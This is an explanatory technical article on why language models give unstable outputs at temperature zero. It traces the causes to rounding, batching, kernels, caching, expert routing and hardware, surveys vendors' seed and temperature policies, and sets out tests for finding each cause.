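# Why language models give unstable outputs at temperature zero, and whether their behaviour can be bounded

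## What a seed and temperature zero fix, and what they leave open

A large language model continues text by computing a score for every possible next fragment. Software picks one fragment, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so in use it is a fixed mathematical function of its input. Developers who want repeatable answers usually set the temperature to zero, which normally means that the software always picks the highest-scoring fragment. Yet the same prompt sent twice at temperature zero can produce different answers, and trivially rewording the prompt can also change the answer.

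Two separate faults make outputs unstable at temperature zero. *Repeat variation* means differences between outputs for an identical prompt under identical settings. It comes from the way servers carry out the arithmetic, and engineers can remove it. *Wording sensitivity* means differences between outputs for prompts that mean the same but differ in their words or formatting. It comes from the function the model computes, so removing repeat variation leaves it unchanged. Anyone who has to test or approve such a system therefore needs to tell the two apart.

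### From a prompt to a token

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow a single request through a toy customer-service agent. The prompt has three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". A token is the unit of text a model operates on, often a word or part of a word. A stack of layers turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Inside the layers, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the last position's vector reflects the whole prompt. The model then multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called its *logit*.

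The toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for an action, and its final vector is (1.0, 0.5). The row for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other logits are 1.35 for "escalate the case", 1.0 for "ask for clarification" and −1.0 for "deny the request". A real model computes each logit in the same way, but its vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and each sum has thousands of terms.

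Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. For the four toy logits this gives:

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
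| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

Temperature changes how much more probable the top token is than the others, but never the ranking of the tokens. The *margin* is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits at one step, here 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15. The first token is exp(margin/T) times as probable as the second: about 3 times at T = 1, and about 99,000 times at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software switches to *greedy decoding*, which always takes the token with the highest logit. If two tokens tie, the software typically takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary list.

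The chosen token is added to the end of the prompt, and the whole computation runs again to choose the next one. One changed token therefore changes the input to every later step. The *divergence point* of two outputs is the position of the first token where they differ.

### What a seed does

At temperatures above zero, the software draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The four probabilities at T = 1 can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "look up" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637, "escalate" the stretch from 0.637 to 0.839, and so on. The software takes a number between 0 and 1 and checks where it falls. For instance, 0.70 selects "escalate". A pseudo-random number generator supplies that number, using an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting value, the *seed*. With the same seed, the generator produces the same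 numbers in the same order.

Sampling can therefore be perfectly repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, older language model, on an ordinary processor and gives each its own random number generator with the same seed. At a temperature of 0.8, sampling from only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, the two copies should produce the same text as long as the software versions match.

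At temperature zero, decoding is greedy and makes no random draws, so a seed has no effect. With sampling on, the seed fixes the draws, but the range of draws that selects each action still depends on the logits. If a tiny change in the arithmetic moves the boundary between "look up" and "escalate" from 0.637 to 0.638, a draw of 0.6375 selects a different action, even with the same seed.

It follows that if two greedy runs of the same model on the same prompt disagree, their logits must have disagreed first.

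### Why one sum can have two results

Logits can differ between runs because computers round. A number format with few bits can represent only some numbers, so results in between round to the nearest one. BF16, which is commonly used to run language models, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and seven for the fraction (its detail). With seven fraction bits, the next number after 1.0 is 1 + 1/128, or about 1.0078, so any result between 1.0 and the halfway point, about 1.0039, rounds to 1.0.

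Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the effect with the sum 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 then gives 1.0043, which is more than halfway from 1.0 to 1.0078 and so rounds up to 1.0078. If each small number is instead added to 1.0 in turn, the two steps give 1.0016 and 1.0027, which both round to 1.0, so the final sum is 1.0.

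The same sum in three formats, with the order of addition as the only difference within each row:

| Format | Total bits | Fraction bits | Gap just above 1.0 | Small numbers first | Each added to 1.0 in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1.0078 | 1.0 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1.0039 | 1.0049 |
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |

FP16 takes up as much memory as BF16 and is more precise, but its extra fraction bits leave it with a much smaller range. Its largest number is 65,504, while BF16 covers nearly the same range as FP32. FP32 needs twice the memory of either and makes the rounding errors far smaller, but it doesn't eliminate them. When Yuan and colleagues add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders, even the FP32 results differ in the last bits.

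A sum is a *reduction*, an operation that combines many numbers into one. Language models run mostly on GPUs, processors that do thousands of calculations at once. A GPU splits a long reduction into pieces, works on them at the same time and combines the partial results. The way it splits a sum determines the order in which the numbers are added, and therefore how the intermediate results are rounded.

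The resulting shift in the logits is usually harmless. If no logit moves by more than some amount ε, the top token can change only where the margin is 2ε or less, so the toy agent, with its margin of 1.15, is safe. Real margins can be much thinner. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy BF16 runs diverging on the same question. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In logits, the margin was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if both logits were in that range, the margins in the two runs differed by a single rounding step. A *token flip* is a change of this kind, in which a small shift in the logits puts a different token first.

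### What "deterministic" can mean

People use the word "deterministic" for at least four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

*Run-to-run determinism*, the narrowest kind, means that the same computation on the same inputs and shapes gives the same bits each time. GPUs have it more often than people tend to think. In Thinking Machines Lab's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He multiplies two large BF16 matrices, repeats the multiplication a thousand times, and finds that every product matches the first exactly. He grants that some *kernels* (programs that each carry out one such operation on a GPU) vary from run to run, but holds that none of the kernels that take a language model from prompt to logits do.

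*Batch invariance* means that a request's output bits do not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Servers process requests from many users together in batches to save time, and changes in the batch are the usual reason the same request gives different outputs when repeated. This is why Horace He can call a server deterministic even though its users get nondeterministic results. The server returns exactly the same bits when given exactly the same set of requests, but each user controls only one request in the set and cannot see the rest.

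A result that is stable on one type of GPU may differ on another, or when an operator spreads the model over four GPUs instead of two. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in twelve configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, and found that greedy outputs in BF16 changed with the configuration. They report the spread over all twelve together, so their headline figures mix the effects of hardware and batch size.

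All three of these properties concern the same input. The fourth is stability when the input changes slightly, and no amount of care with the arithmetic can supply it. Take this two-line program as a stand-in for a model that decides on loan applications:

```python
def answer(prompt):
    return "approve" if len(prompt) % 2 == 0 else "refuse"
```

A program that approves any prompt with an even number of characters and refuses the rest returns the same result on every run, in every batch and on every machine. It fully meets the first three standards, but nobody should use it, because adding one space to the end of a prompt reverses its decision. Conversely, a model can produce the same text repeatedly even though the bits of its logits vary, if the top token leads the others by a wide margin at every step.

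*Bounded behaviour* means that, for every input in a stated set, the output has a stated property. A bound restricts each output on its own, whereas the four properties compare one output with another. "The agent never pays a refund above $100" is a bound. A model that samples at a high temperature can satisfy it if ordinary code checks the amount before any money moves, while a model that repeats itself perfectly can break it every time. The two-line program is bounded because it can return only "approve" or "refuse", but the bound does not make its decisions any better. A *certificate* is a proof that such a property holds for every input in the set. The property can be stability itself, with a prompt and all its small variations as the set.

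### What vendors promise

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic do not promise identical outputs for identical requests, and the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models no longer accept some of the settings that developers had used to try to get them.

When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023, it told developers that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other request settings and the "system fingerprint" all matched. The fingerprint is a code in each response that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI attributed the remaining differences to "the inherent non-determinism of our models", although the model is a fixed function and the differences arise in serving it. OpenAI has since deprecated the setting. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the company's older interface, still lists it with the warning "Determinism is not guaranteed", but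 OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still recommends the seed as the way to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs.

OpenAI now encourages developers to use a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that Responses has no seed setting, though this is not an official statement. One reply suggests setting top-p to one in a million. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share. At such a low value only the most probable token remains, which amounts to greedy decoding and does not stop the logits from varying.

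Support for temperature is also shrinking. The older interface still lists it, with a range from 0 to 2, but not every model accepts it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which implies that those two don't accept a temperature at all. The guide gives the same instruction for the option that returns the log probabilities of the leading tokens. At a temperature of 1, the difference between the top two log probabilities is the margin, so customers who use these models with reasoning on also lose the direct way to see how close a token was to flipping.

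Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, warns more bluntly that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match. In its own demonstration, it sends the same request for a story about the universe three times with the seed 42. Two of the stories match up to the appearance of "a tiny point of light" and then diverge.

Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has returned an error when a request sets temperature to anything other than its default value, including for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic tells customers who used temperature zero for determinism that the setting "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A developer who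 sends temperature zero through OpenRouter may therefore see no error and wrongly believe that greedy decoding is on.

Developers who run openly available models on their own machines control both the seed and the temperature. Thinking Machines Lab points out that their outputs still vary at temperature zero under vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models.

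## Tracing why identical requests get different answers

The unpredictable order in which a GPU finishes parallel additions is rarely why a language model answers identical requests differently. Most people who notice the variation blame parallel hardware, because a GPU does thousands of additions at once and the order in which they finish can change the rounding. One user in *A question on determinism*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, blames "inherent non determinism in GPU calculations". An engineer who makes the same assumption will look for the fault in the wrong place.

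### Unordered additions

Suppose 100 cores, the independent processing units of a GPU, each hold one number, and a program needs the total. With an *atomic add*, each core adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but the order depends on which core finishes first. Two runs on the same input can therefore round differently and produce totals with different bits.

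Thinking Machines Lab accepts this account of atomic adds but denies that it explains language models. When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication, the results agreed despite low precision and heavy parallelism. Programmers can avoid atomic adds in two ways. If a kernel has 500 sums to do, each core can compute whole sums by itself. If there is only one sum of 100 numbers, five cores can add up 20 numbers each, and a final step can add the five results in a fixed order. Neither method slows the kernel much, so a model's pass from prompt to logits usually contains no atomic adds. The only common language-model operation that still benefits from them is the backward pass of attention, which runs only during training.

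Researchers disagree about whether split-K matrix multiplication, which divides each sum among several cores, combines the partial sums in a fixed order. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, say the order varies with thread scheduling. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, also describe the classic version as a race between atomic adds. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, agree with Thinking Machines Lab that the kernels between prompt and logits use no atomic reductions. Much of the dispute arises because the name "split-K" covers both a design that ends in atomic adds and one that ends in an ordered final step. Thinking Machines Lab itself claims run-to-run determinism only for most common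 matrix multiplication kernels. Whether a server has the race therefore depends on which kernels are installed on it.

An engineer can send the same request repeatedly, one at a time, to an otherwise idle server with any reuse of earlier computation switched off, and compare the log probabilities bit by bit. If they differ, some operation is adding numbers in an uncontrolled order. Comparing only the text is a weaker test, because most small changes in the logits don't change which token is chosen.

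Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reran the same prompts five times without changing the setup and found different text on slightly under 1% of them. Verma did not trace the cause, which could be a race condition or slight changes in how the software grouped the prompts.

### Server load

If the same batch gives the same bits, the variation users see must come from changes in the batch, which Thinking Machines Lab attributes to other people's traffic. A request that runs alone at night may share a batch with dozens of others at noon. Kernels divide up their sums according to the amount of work, so traffic can change the order of addition.

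The lab demonstrates the effect with a script that multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplies only the first row by that same second matrix. Mathematically, the other 2,047 rows should not affect the first row's result, yet the two versions of it differ by as much as 1,669.25. The example exaggerates the size of the error because the entries run from −1,000 to 1,000, so single products can reach a million and then largely cancel when added. But running the script again on the same machine gives the same difference, which rules out a race condition as the cause. Servers running on ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips have this problem too.

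Usually, the size of the batch can affect the answer, but the contents of the other requests can't. Gond and colleagues observe that most kernels treat all rows of a batch alike and change their method only when the batch changes shape. Thinking Machines Lab names one exception, a multiplication method called stream-K, which divides the sums differently in different parts of the output, so a request's position in the batch can also affect the exact bits of its result.

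Testing whether load changes a model's outputs requires a reference run. For theirs, Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and then reran them at six requests per second. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they diverged. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also treats batch size as the source of variation for a model on a single GPU, and varies it from 2 to 16.

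A single prompt is not enough for this test. Verma ran one prompt alone, then in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, starting at token 58. When Verma later repeated the sweep five times, the same model gave the same answer every time. Matching outputs at a few batch sizes therefore do not show that the server's output is independent of batch size, and one mismatch is weak evidence of how often it will recur.

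### Matrix multiplication and the split sum

Serving software usually has several kernels for the same operation and often chooses among them by the number of tokens in the batch. Xin and colleagues point out that this choice alone can change the output. Each kernel may always add numbers in the same order, but if two kernels use different orders, switching between them changes the rounding.

A matrix multiplication consists of many sums, one for each entry of the output. A typical kernel divides the output into rectangular *tiles* and assigns each tile to one core, which computes every sum in it. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 1,024 by 1,024 output is divided into 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy. Smaller batches produce even fewer tiles, so the software may switch to a different tile size or kernel.

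Most of these kernels use tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. Different instructions may add in different orders. An instruction built for 256 rows would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so a smaller instruction is faster. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

Split-K is another way to occupy idle cores. K is the conventional name for the number of terms in each sum, and split-K gives each core a segment of those terms. Its effect can be shown in decimal arithmetic that keeps only three significant digits, using a sum of eight terms: 123 followed by seven 0.4s. The exact total is 125.8.

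| Segments | Partial sums | Combining them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 + 0.4 = 123.4, which rounds to 123, seven times over | Nothing to combine | 123 |
| 2 | 123 and 1.6 | 124.6 rounds to 125 | 125 |
| 4 | 123, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 | 123.8 rounds to 124, 124.8 to 125, 125.8 to 126 | 126 |

In one long sum, each 0.4 is too small to register against 123. Splitting the sum into segments lets the small terms add up first, so their total is large enough to register. Each row gives the same result every time, with no race condition, but a server that switches between rows as its load changes will still give users varying results. More segments give a better answer in this example, but other numbers could reverse that.

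Real kernels make much smaller errors because they commonly add in FP32. They then often round the total to BF16 for the next operation. This rounding removes most of the differences, but when a total lies near the boundary between two BF16 numbers, a tiny difference can become a whole BF16 step.

An engineer can test matrix multiplication without running a model. They can multiply the same row alone, then as part of larger batches of every size the server uses, and check which batch sizes change the bits in that row's result.

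### Attention and the prefix cache

Attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens. The server stores two vectors for each token it has processed, a key and a value, in the *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them. It processes the prompt's tokens together in a phase called *prefill*, then generates the answer one token at a time in a phase called *decode*.

During decode, each request contributes only one new token, so a small batch leaves most of the GPU idle. To use the idle cores, attention kernels split the stored tokens among them. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, splitting 1,000 stored tokens four ways gives each core 250. A larger batch needs fewer splits to fill the GPU, so the same 1,000 tokens are grouped differently. According to Xin and colleagues, FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, sets both the number of splits and the tile width based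 on the batch.

The natural test is to fix the number of splits at one and repeat the load test. Gond and colleagues list FlashAttention-3 as batch-invariant at that setting. But tile width may also need to be held constant. For attention heads of size 64, Xin and colleagues found two tile widths that gave different values for 31 of 32 log probabilities.

*Prefix caching* can make identical requests get different answers even when the server has no other traffic. The server keeps the KV cache from one request and reuses it for a later one that begins with the same tokens, such as standing instructions. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, the kernel makes five blocks, with 32, 32 and 16 of the stored tokens and 32 and 16 of the new ones. If nothing is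 in the cache, the same 128 tokens make four full blocks, and this different grouping can change the rounding.

Two identical requests can therefore get different answers even on an idle server, because the cache is empty for the first and filled for the second. The boundary also moves during conversations, because a reply that the server generated token by token in one turn may go through prefill in the next, as part of the prompt. In an example from Xin and colleagues, the keys are grouped differently if the server prefills 100 tokens and decodes 50 than if it prefills all 150.

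Verma ran the same prompts through three families of models with prefix caching on and then off, and found that the text changed for 30% to 52% of prompts. The comparison identified prefix caching as the setting responsible, but did not show which operation inside the server first produced different numbers.

### All-reduce and mixture-of-experts layers

When an operator spreads a model over several GPUs, some sums end with an *all-reduce*, which adds the partial results from every GPU and gives each GPU the total. Xin and colleagues report that the software picks an all-reduce algorithm based on the amount of data to send, which grows with the batch. Some algorithms give results that depend on the batch even when the software always uses the same one. Gond and colleagues list the ring algorithm, in which partial sums travel from one GPU to the next, as neither batch-invariant nor independent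 of position, but they list a tree-based version as having both properties under specific settings. To check whether the all-reduce is responsible, an operator can repeat the load test using only the tree-based version with those settings. If the model fits on one GPU, the operator can instead run the test there, which removes the all-reduce.

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The kernel for these layers takes its settings from the table row nearest to the batch's token count. The batch's size can therefore change the settings, but this does not necessarily change the output. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, Xin and colleagues found that all 18 tuned settings gave bitwise identical results. Engineers have to measure each deployment, because they could not have predicted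 from the source code that these settings would agree while the two attention tile widths would not.

Mixture-of-experts models may also be more sensitive to small differences. A slight change in a token's vector can make the router choose another expert, which does a different calculation. In Verma's repeated sweeps over batch sizes, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two distinct answers and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave an average of 3.8. Of two models without experts, one gave a single answer and the other gave two. The models differ in size and design, and Verma did not record which experts they used, so the comparison can't show that routing caused the difference.

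### Competition for experts, and the 2023 conjecture about GPT-4

Routing can also make one user's answer depend on another user's text. Some mixture-of-experts systems limit how many tokens each expert can process from a batch. If an expert has room for two tokens and three are routed to it, one must skip that expert or go to another, and which one can depend on the other requests in the batch. This can happen even with exact arithmetic, because the displaced token goes through a different calculation.

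In August 2023 Sherman Chann conjectured in a blog post, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*, that this competition explained why GPT-4's outputs varied at temperature zero. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had not published the model's design. The conjecture may be right about GPT-4, but it cannot explain every case, because Llama-3.1-8B has no experts and its outputs still changed with load in the test by Gond and colleagues.

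Batch-invariant arithmetic also cannot fix differences caused by competition for experts. Xin and colleagues state that their method works only if each request's output is mathematically a function of its own input alone.

To test whether requests are competing for experts, an engineer can keep the number and length of the other requests fixed and change only their text. With most kernels, rounding should then stay the same, so a changed output suggests that routing is the cause. Rerunning in FP32 is a second check, because it shrinks rounding differences but does not increase an expert's capacity.

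### GPU model, number of GPUs and software

The remaining technical causes can change an output even when the request runs alone. Yuan and colleagues reported the effects of hardware and batch size together, but later work separates them.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether changing only the GPU model changes the results. They ran seven matrix multiplications in FP32, with identical inputs and NVIDIA's standard library, on an A100, an L40S and an H100, three NVIDIA GPUs of different generations. The A100 and L40S gave different bits on all seven, the H100 and L40S on five, and the A100 and H100 on four. Where two results differed, at least 88% of their entries did, although the largest gap was only about five millionths of the output's scale.

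Identical requests can get different answers on different GPUs partly because the library chooses different kernels for each GPU. The internal rounding of tensor cores also changes between generations, and NVIDIA does not document it. Tensor cores often run nominally FP32 multiplications in TF32, a format that keeps only 10 fraction bits, unless the operator disables TF32.

Some software also times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on all three GPUs, and it chose the same version on all of them for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine shapes, because the ranking of versions with nearly equal speeds varied between timings. A server that runs this search at startup may therefore change its output after a restart, even with the same hardware, software and model.

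Changing the number of GPUs has much the same effect as changing the number of segments in the worked sum. *Tensor parallelism* divides each layer's matrices among GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. If each GPU computes different entries of the output, every sum is computed on a single GPU and its result doesn't change. If each GPU instead holds a share of the terms in every sum, an all-reduce must add the partial results. The worked sum, split this second way, comes to 125 on two GPUs and can come to 126 on four, even if the all-reduce always adds in the same order.

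Zhang and colleagues ran the same competition mathematics problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs, and the outputs differed across all four setups, even with batch-invariant kernels. Assigning whole layers to different GPUs would instead leave every sum intact, and giving each GPU a full copy of the model would change only how many requests share a batch.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds driver versions and library updates to the list of causes. Verma shows how to test one software component at a time. Verma kept the model, prompts and serving program fixed and replaced the attention library FlashAttention with FlashInfer. The text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with under 1% in reruns without the swap. Comparing the two rates shows how much of the change came from the library.

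Replacing the whole serving program can change the default settings as well as the arithmetic. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's score on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs. They traced the variation partly to numerical differences and partly to default settings that users could correct. An engineer should therefore compare the defaults before investigating the kernels.

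### Silent model updates

A vendor may also replace a model without changing its name. Hydari and Iqbal list the model version, batch composition, numerical routines and routing among the conditions of a managed service that a seed usually cannot hold constant. Using a dated version, where the vendor offers one, removes the model version as a possible change, but it doesn't guarantee the same GPUs or serving software.

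Customers can watch for updates by sending a fixed set of prompts several times a day and saving the answers, along with log probabilities where the service returns them. Changes in load tend to make the results move back and forth among the same few answers. An update is more likely to change the answers to many prompts at once, and the old answers do not return. But customers may not be able to distinguish new weights from a new GPU or a new version of the serving software. A change in OpenAI's system fingerprint can confirm that something changed, but the system may still have changed if the fingerprint is the same.

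### The order in which to test

The first thing to check is whether the requests were identical. Llama 3.2's chat template, the text that the software wraps around a user's message, normally inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when test runs spanned two calendar days, GPUs that would otherwise have agreed diverged by up to 37.6%. This looked like a hardware effect, but the changed date in the prompt caused it, so they fixed the date for all their reported experiments.

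Agents make it easier to mistake different requests for identical ones, because their software may add retrieved documents, stored memories and a list of tools to each prompt. Hydari and Iqbal note that when these additions differ, the call has not been repeated under the same conditions. Anyone investigating should compare the token sequences the model received, not the messages the user typed, and confirm that greedy decoding was on.

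Once the prompts are confirmed to be identical, the engineer can repeat one request on an idle server with prefix caching off. If the outputs are not bitwise identical, the engineer cannot trust later comparisons until they find the race condition or self-tuning kernel responsible. If the outputs match, the engineer can add load and, if that changes them, hold the batch-dependent settings constant one at a time. Tests of GPU count, GPU model and software come last because they need other machines or installations, and they should start with a batch size of one. Each comparison needs many prompts and a rerun in which nothing changes.

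Customers of a hosted model can do little of this. They can compare prompts and track a fixed set of answers over time, but they can't see the batch or keep it constant. The table lists the causes in the order to test for them.

| Cause | Who can control it | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompt, such as a new date or retrieved text | Whoever builds the prompt | Compare the token sequences that reached the model |
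| Unordered additions | Server operator | Repeat one request on an idle server with prefix caching off, and compare log probabilities bit by bit |
| Server load | Server operator | Run prompts one at a time, then again under load |
| Kernel, tile size or split-K | Server operator | Multiply the same row alone and in batches of different sizes |
| Attention splits | Server operator | Repeat the load test with one split and a fixed tile width |
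| Prefix caching | Server operator | Run the same prompts with the cache on and off |
| Choice of all-reduce | Server operator | Repeat the load test with one fixed algorithm, or on one GPU |
| Mixture-of-experts settings | Server operator | Repeat the load test with one fixed row of the settings table |
| Limited expert capacity | Model developer and server operator | Keep the batch's shape and change only the other requests' text |
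| Number of GPUs | Server operator | Run prompts one at a time on one, two and four GPUs |
| GPU model | Server operator, or a customer who rents a specific GPU | Run identical matrix multiplications on each model and compare the bits |
| Software version, attention library or self-tuning | Server operator | Change one component, or restart the server, and compare with a rerun in which nothing changed |
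| Silent model update | Vendor | Send fixed prompts on a schedule and look for a lasting shift |

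## How a small difference becomes a different answer

Rounding errors and rewordings both change an answer by shifting the logits until a different token has the highest logit, and the model then continues the text from that token. Rounding usually shifts the logits only slightly, so it matters mainly when the top tokens are nearly tied and in long answers, while rewording the prompt is a much larger change from the start.

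### The flip condition

Let z₁ be the highest logit at some step and z₂ the second highest, so the margin is m = z₁ − z₂. Suppose a disturbance moves the logits, but none of them by more than d. The top token's logit is then still at least z₁ − d, and no other logit can exceed z₂ + d. The top token's new lead over any rival is therefore at least

(z₁ − d) − (z₂ + d) = m − 2d

If the margin exceeds 2d, the top token cannot change. If the margin is 2d or less, the top token may change but does not have to, because the margin stays the same when both logits shift by the same amount. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

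The near-tie that Yuan and colleagues recorded between "know" and "have" shows that a small change in one logit can change which token is chosen. In the second run, "have" and the next three candidates all became about 6% more probable, so the differences between their logits barely changed. Only the logit for "know" fell relative to the others, by about 0.125. If the logits were between 16 and 32, a single BF16 rounding step could account for that drop.

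If no logit moves by more than d = 0.125, the top token stays on top whenever its logit leads the nearest rival's by more than 0.25. That lead makes it at least 1.28 times as probable as the rival. Where two tokens share nearly all the probability, a 60% to 40% split is safe, but a 55% to 45% split may not be. These figures hold only for this value of d. An operator can estimate d on a particular server by running the same prompts in two configurations and comparing the logits up to the point where the outputs diverge.

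More precise arithmetic makes d smaller, which leaves fewer positions where a flip is possible. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on a set of mathematics problems in their twelve configurations. The outputs diverged on over 90% of the problems in BF16 but on 2.2% in FP32, usually at a later token. The reasoning models often had minimal margins, so even a small d could cause a flip.

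### Compounding over a long answer

A flip that is very unlikely at any one token can become likely over a long answer. If each token has the same chance p of flipping, and flips at different tokens are independent, the chance that two runs have diverged by token n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001, each token has a 99.99% chance of coming out the same. The chance that 10,000 tokens all come out the same is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of divergence is about 63%. The table includes 2,048 and 32,768 tokens because Yuan and colleagues capped outputs at these lengths for ordinary and reasoning models, respectively.

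| Flip chance per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 27.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 63.2% | 96.2% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 87.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In practice, flip chances vary from token to token. The flip condition makes them zero wherever the margin is wide, so nearly all the risk sits at a few near-ties. Within one answer, this unevenness has little effect on the chance of divergence, which depends almost entirely on the sum of the flip chances when they are small. Differences between answers have a larger effect. Suppose half of all prompts lead to text with no near-ties, while the other half have a flip chance of 0.0002 per token. The average is still 0.0001, but after 10,000 tokens only about 43% of the answers have diverged, because half of them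 have no risk of diverging.

Independence is also a simplification. Two fixed configurations of a deterministic server will produce different tokens at a given near-tie either every time or never. The probability comes from varying the prompts and configurations, including which batch a request joins.

Under the same formula, divergence on 90% of problems in BF16 corresponds to about 2.3 expected flips per problem, and divergence on 2.2% in FP32 to about 0.022. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, moving from BF16 to FP32 made flips roughly a hundred times rarer. Both percentages count a problem as diverged if any of the twelve configurations disagreed, so two particular configurations would disagree less often.

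The formula applies only up to the first token where the two runs differ. After that, the runs have different inputs, so later differences no longer measure rounding. The texts may make the same point in other words or follow different lines of reasoning, and only some of these changes affect whether the final answer is correct.

### Rounding errors between the first layer and the last

The value of d depends on how a rounding error changes as it passes through the model. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b, mostly in FP32. They added a tiny step of length ε, in a chosen direction, to a vector entering the first layer. Then they measured how far the final vector moved, which the model multiplies by the vocabulary matrix to get the logits. Dividing that distance by ε gives an amplification factor.

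In exact arithmetic, the factor by which a very small step grows depends only on its direction. For the prompt "The capital of France is", calculus gives a factor of 615.3 in the most sensitive direction and practically zero in the least sensitive. At ε = 0.1, the measured factors were generally larger in the more sensitive directions. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, this pattern largely disappeared, and a step in a random direction grew about as much as steps in the sensitive ones.

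A program that rounds its input to the nearest hundredth and then doubles it shows why the size of the step matters. If the input rises by 1, the output rises by 2, which gives the correct factor of 2. If the input rises by 0.0001, the output usually stays the same, but about one time in a hundred the input crosses a rounding boundary and the output jumps by 0.02, which is 200 times the change in the input.

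Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the *constant* regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it and the output stays bit-for-bit identical. In the *chaotic* regime, the change survives, but rounding errors determine how far the output moves. In the *signal-dominated* regime, the change is large enough that its effect outweighs the rounding errors. They found the same three regimes in BF16, FP32 and FP64 (a 64-bit format), with higher precision moving the boundaries between them towards smaller changes.

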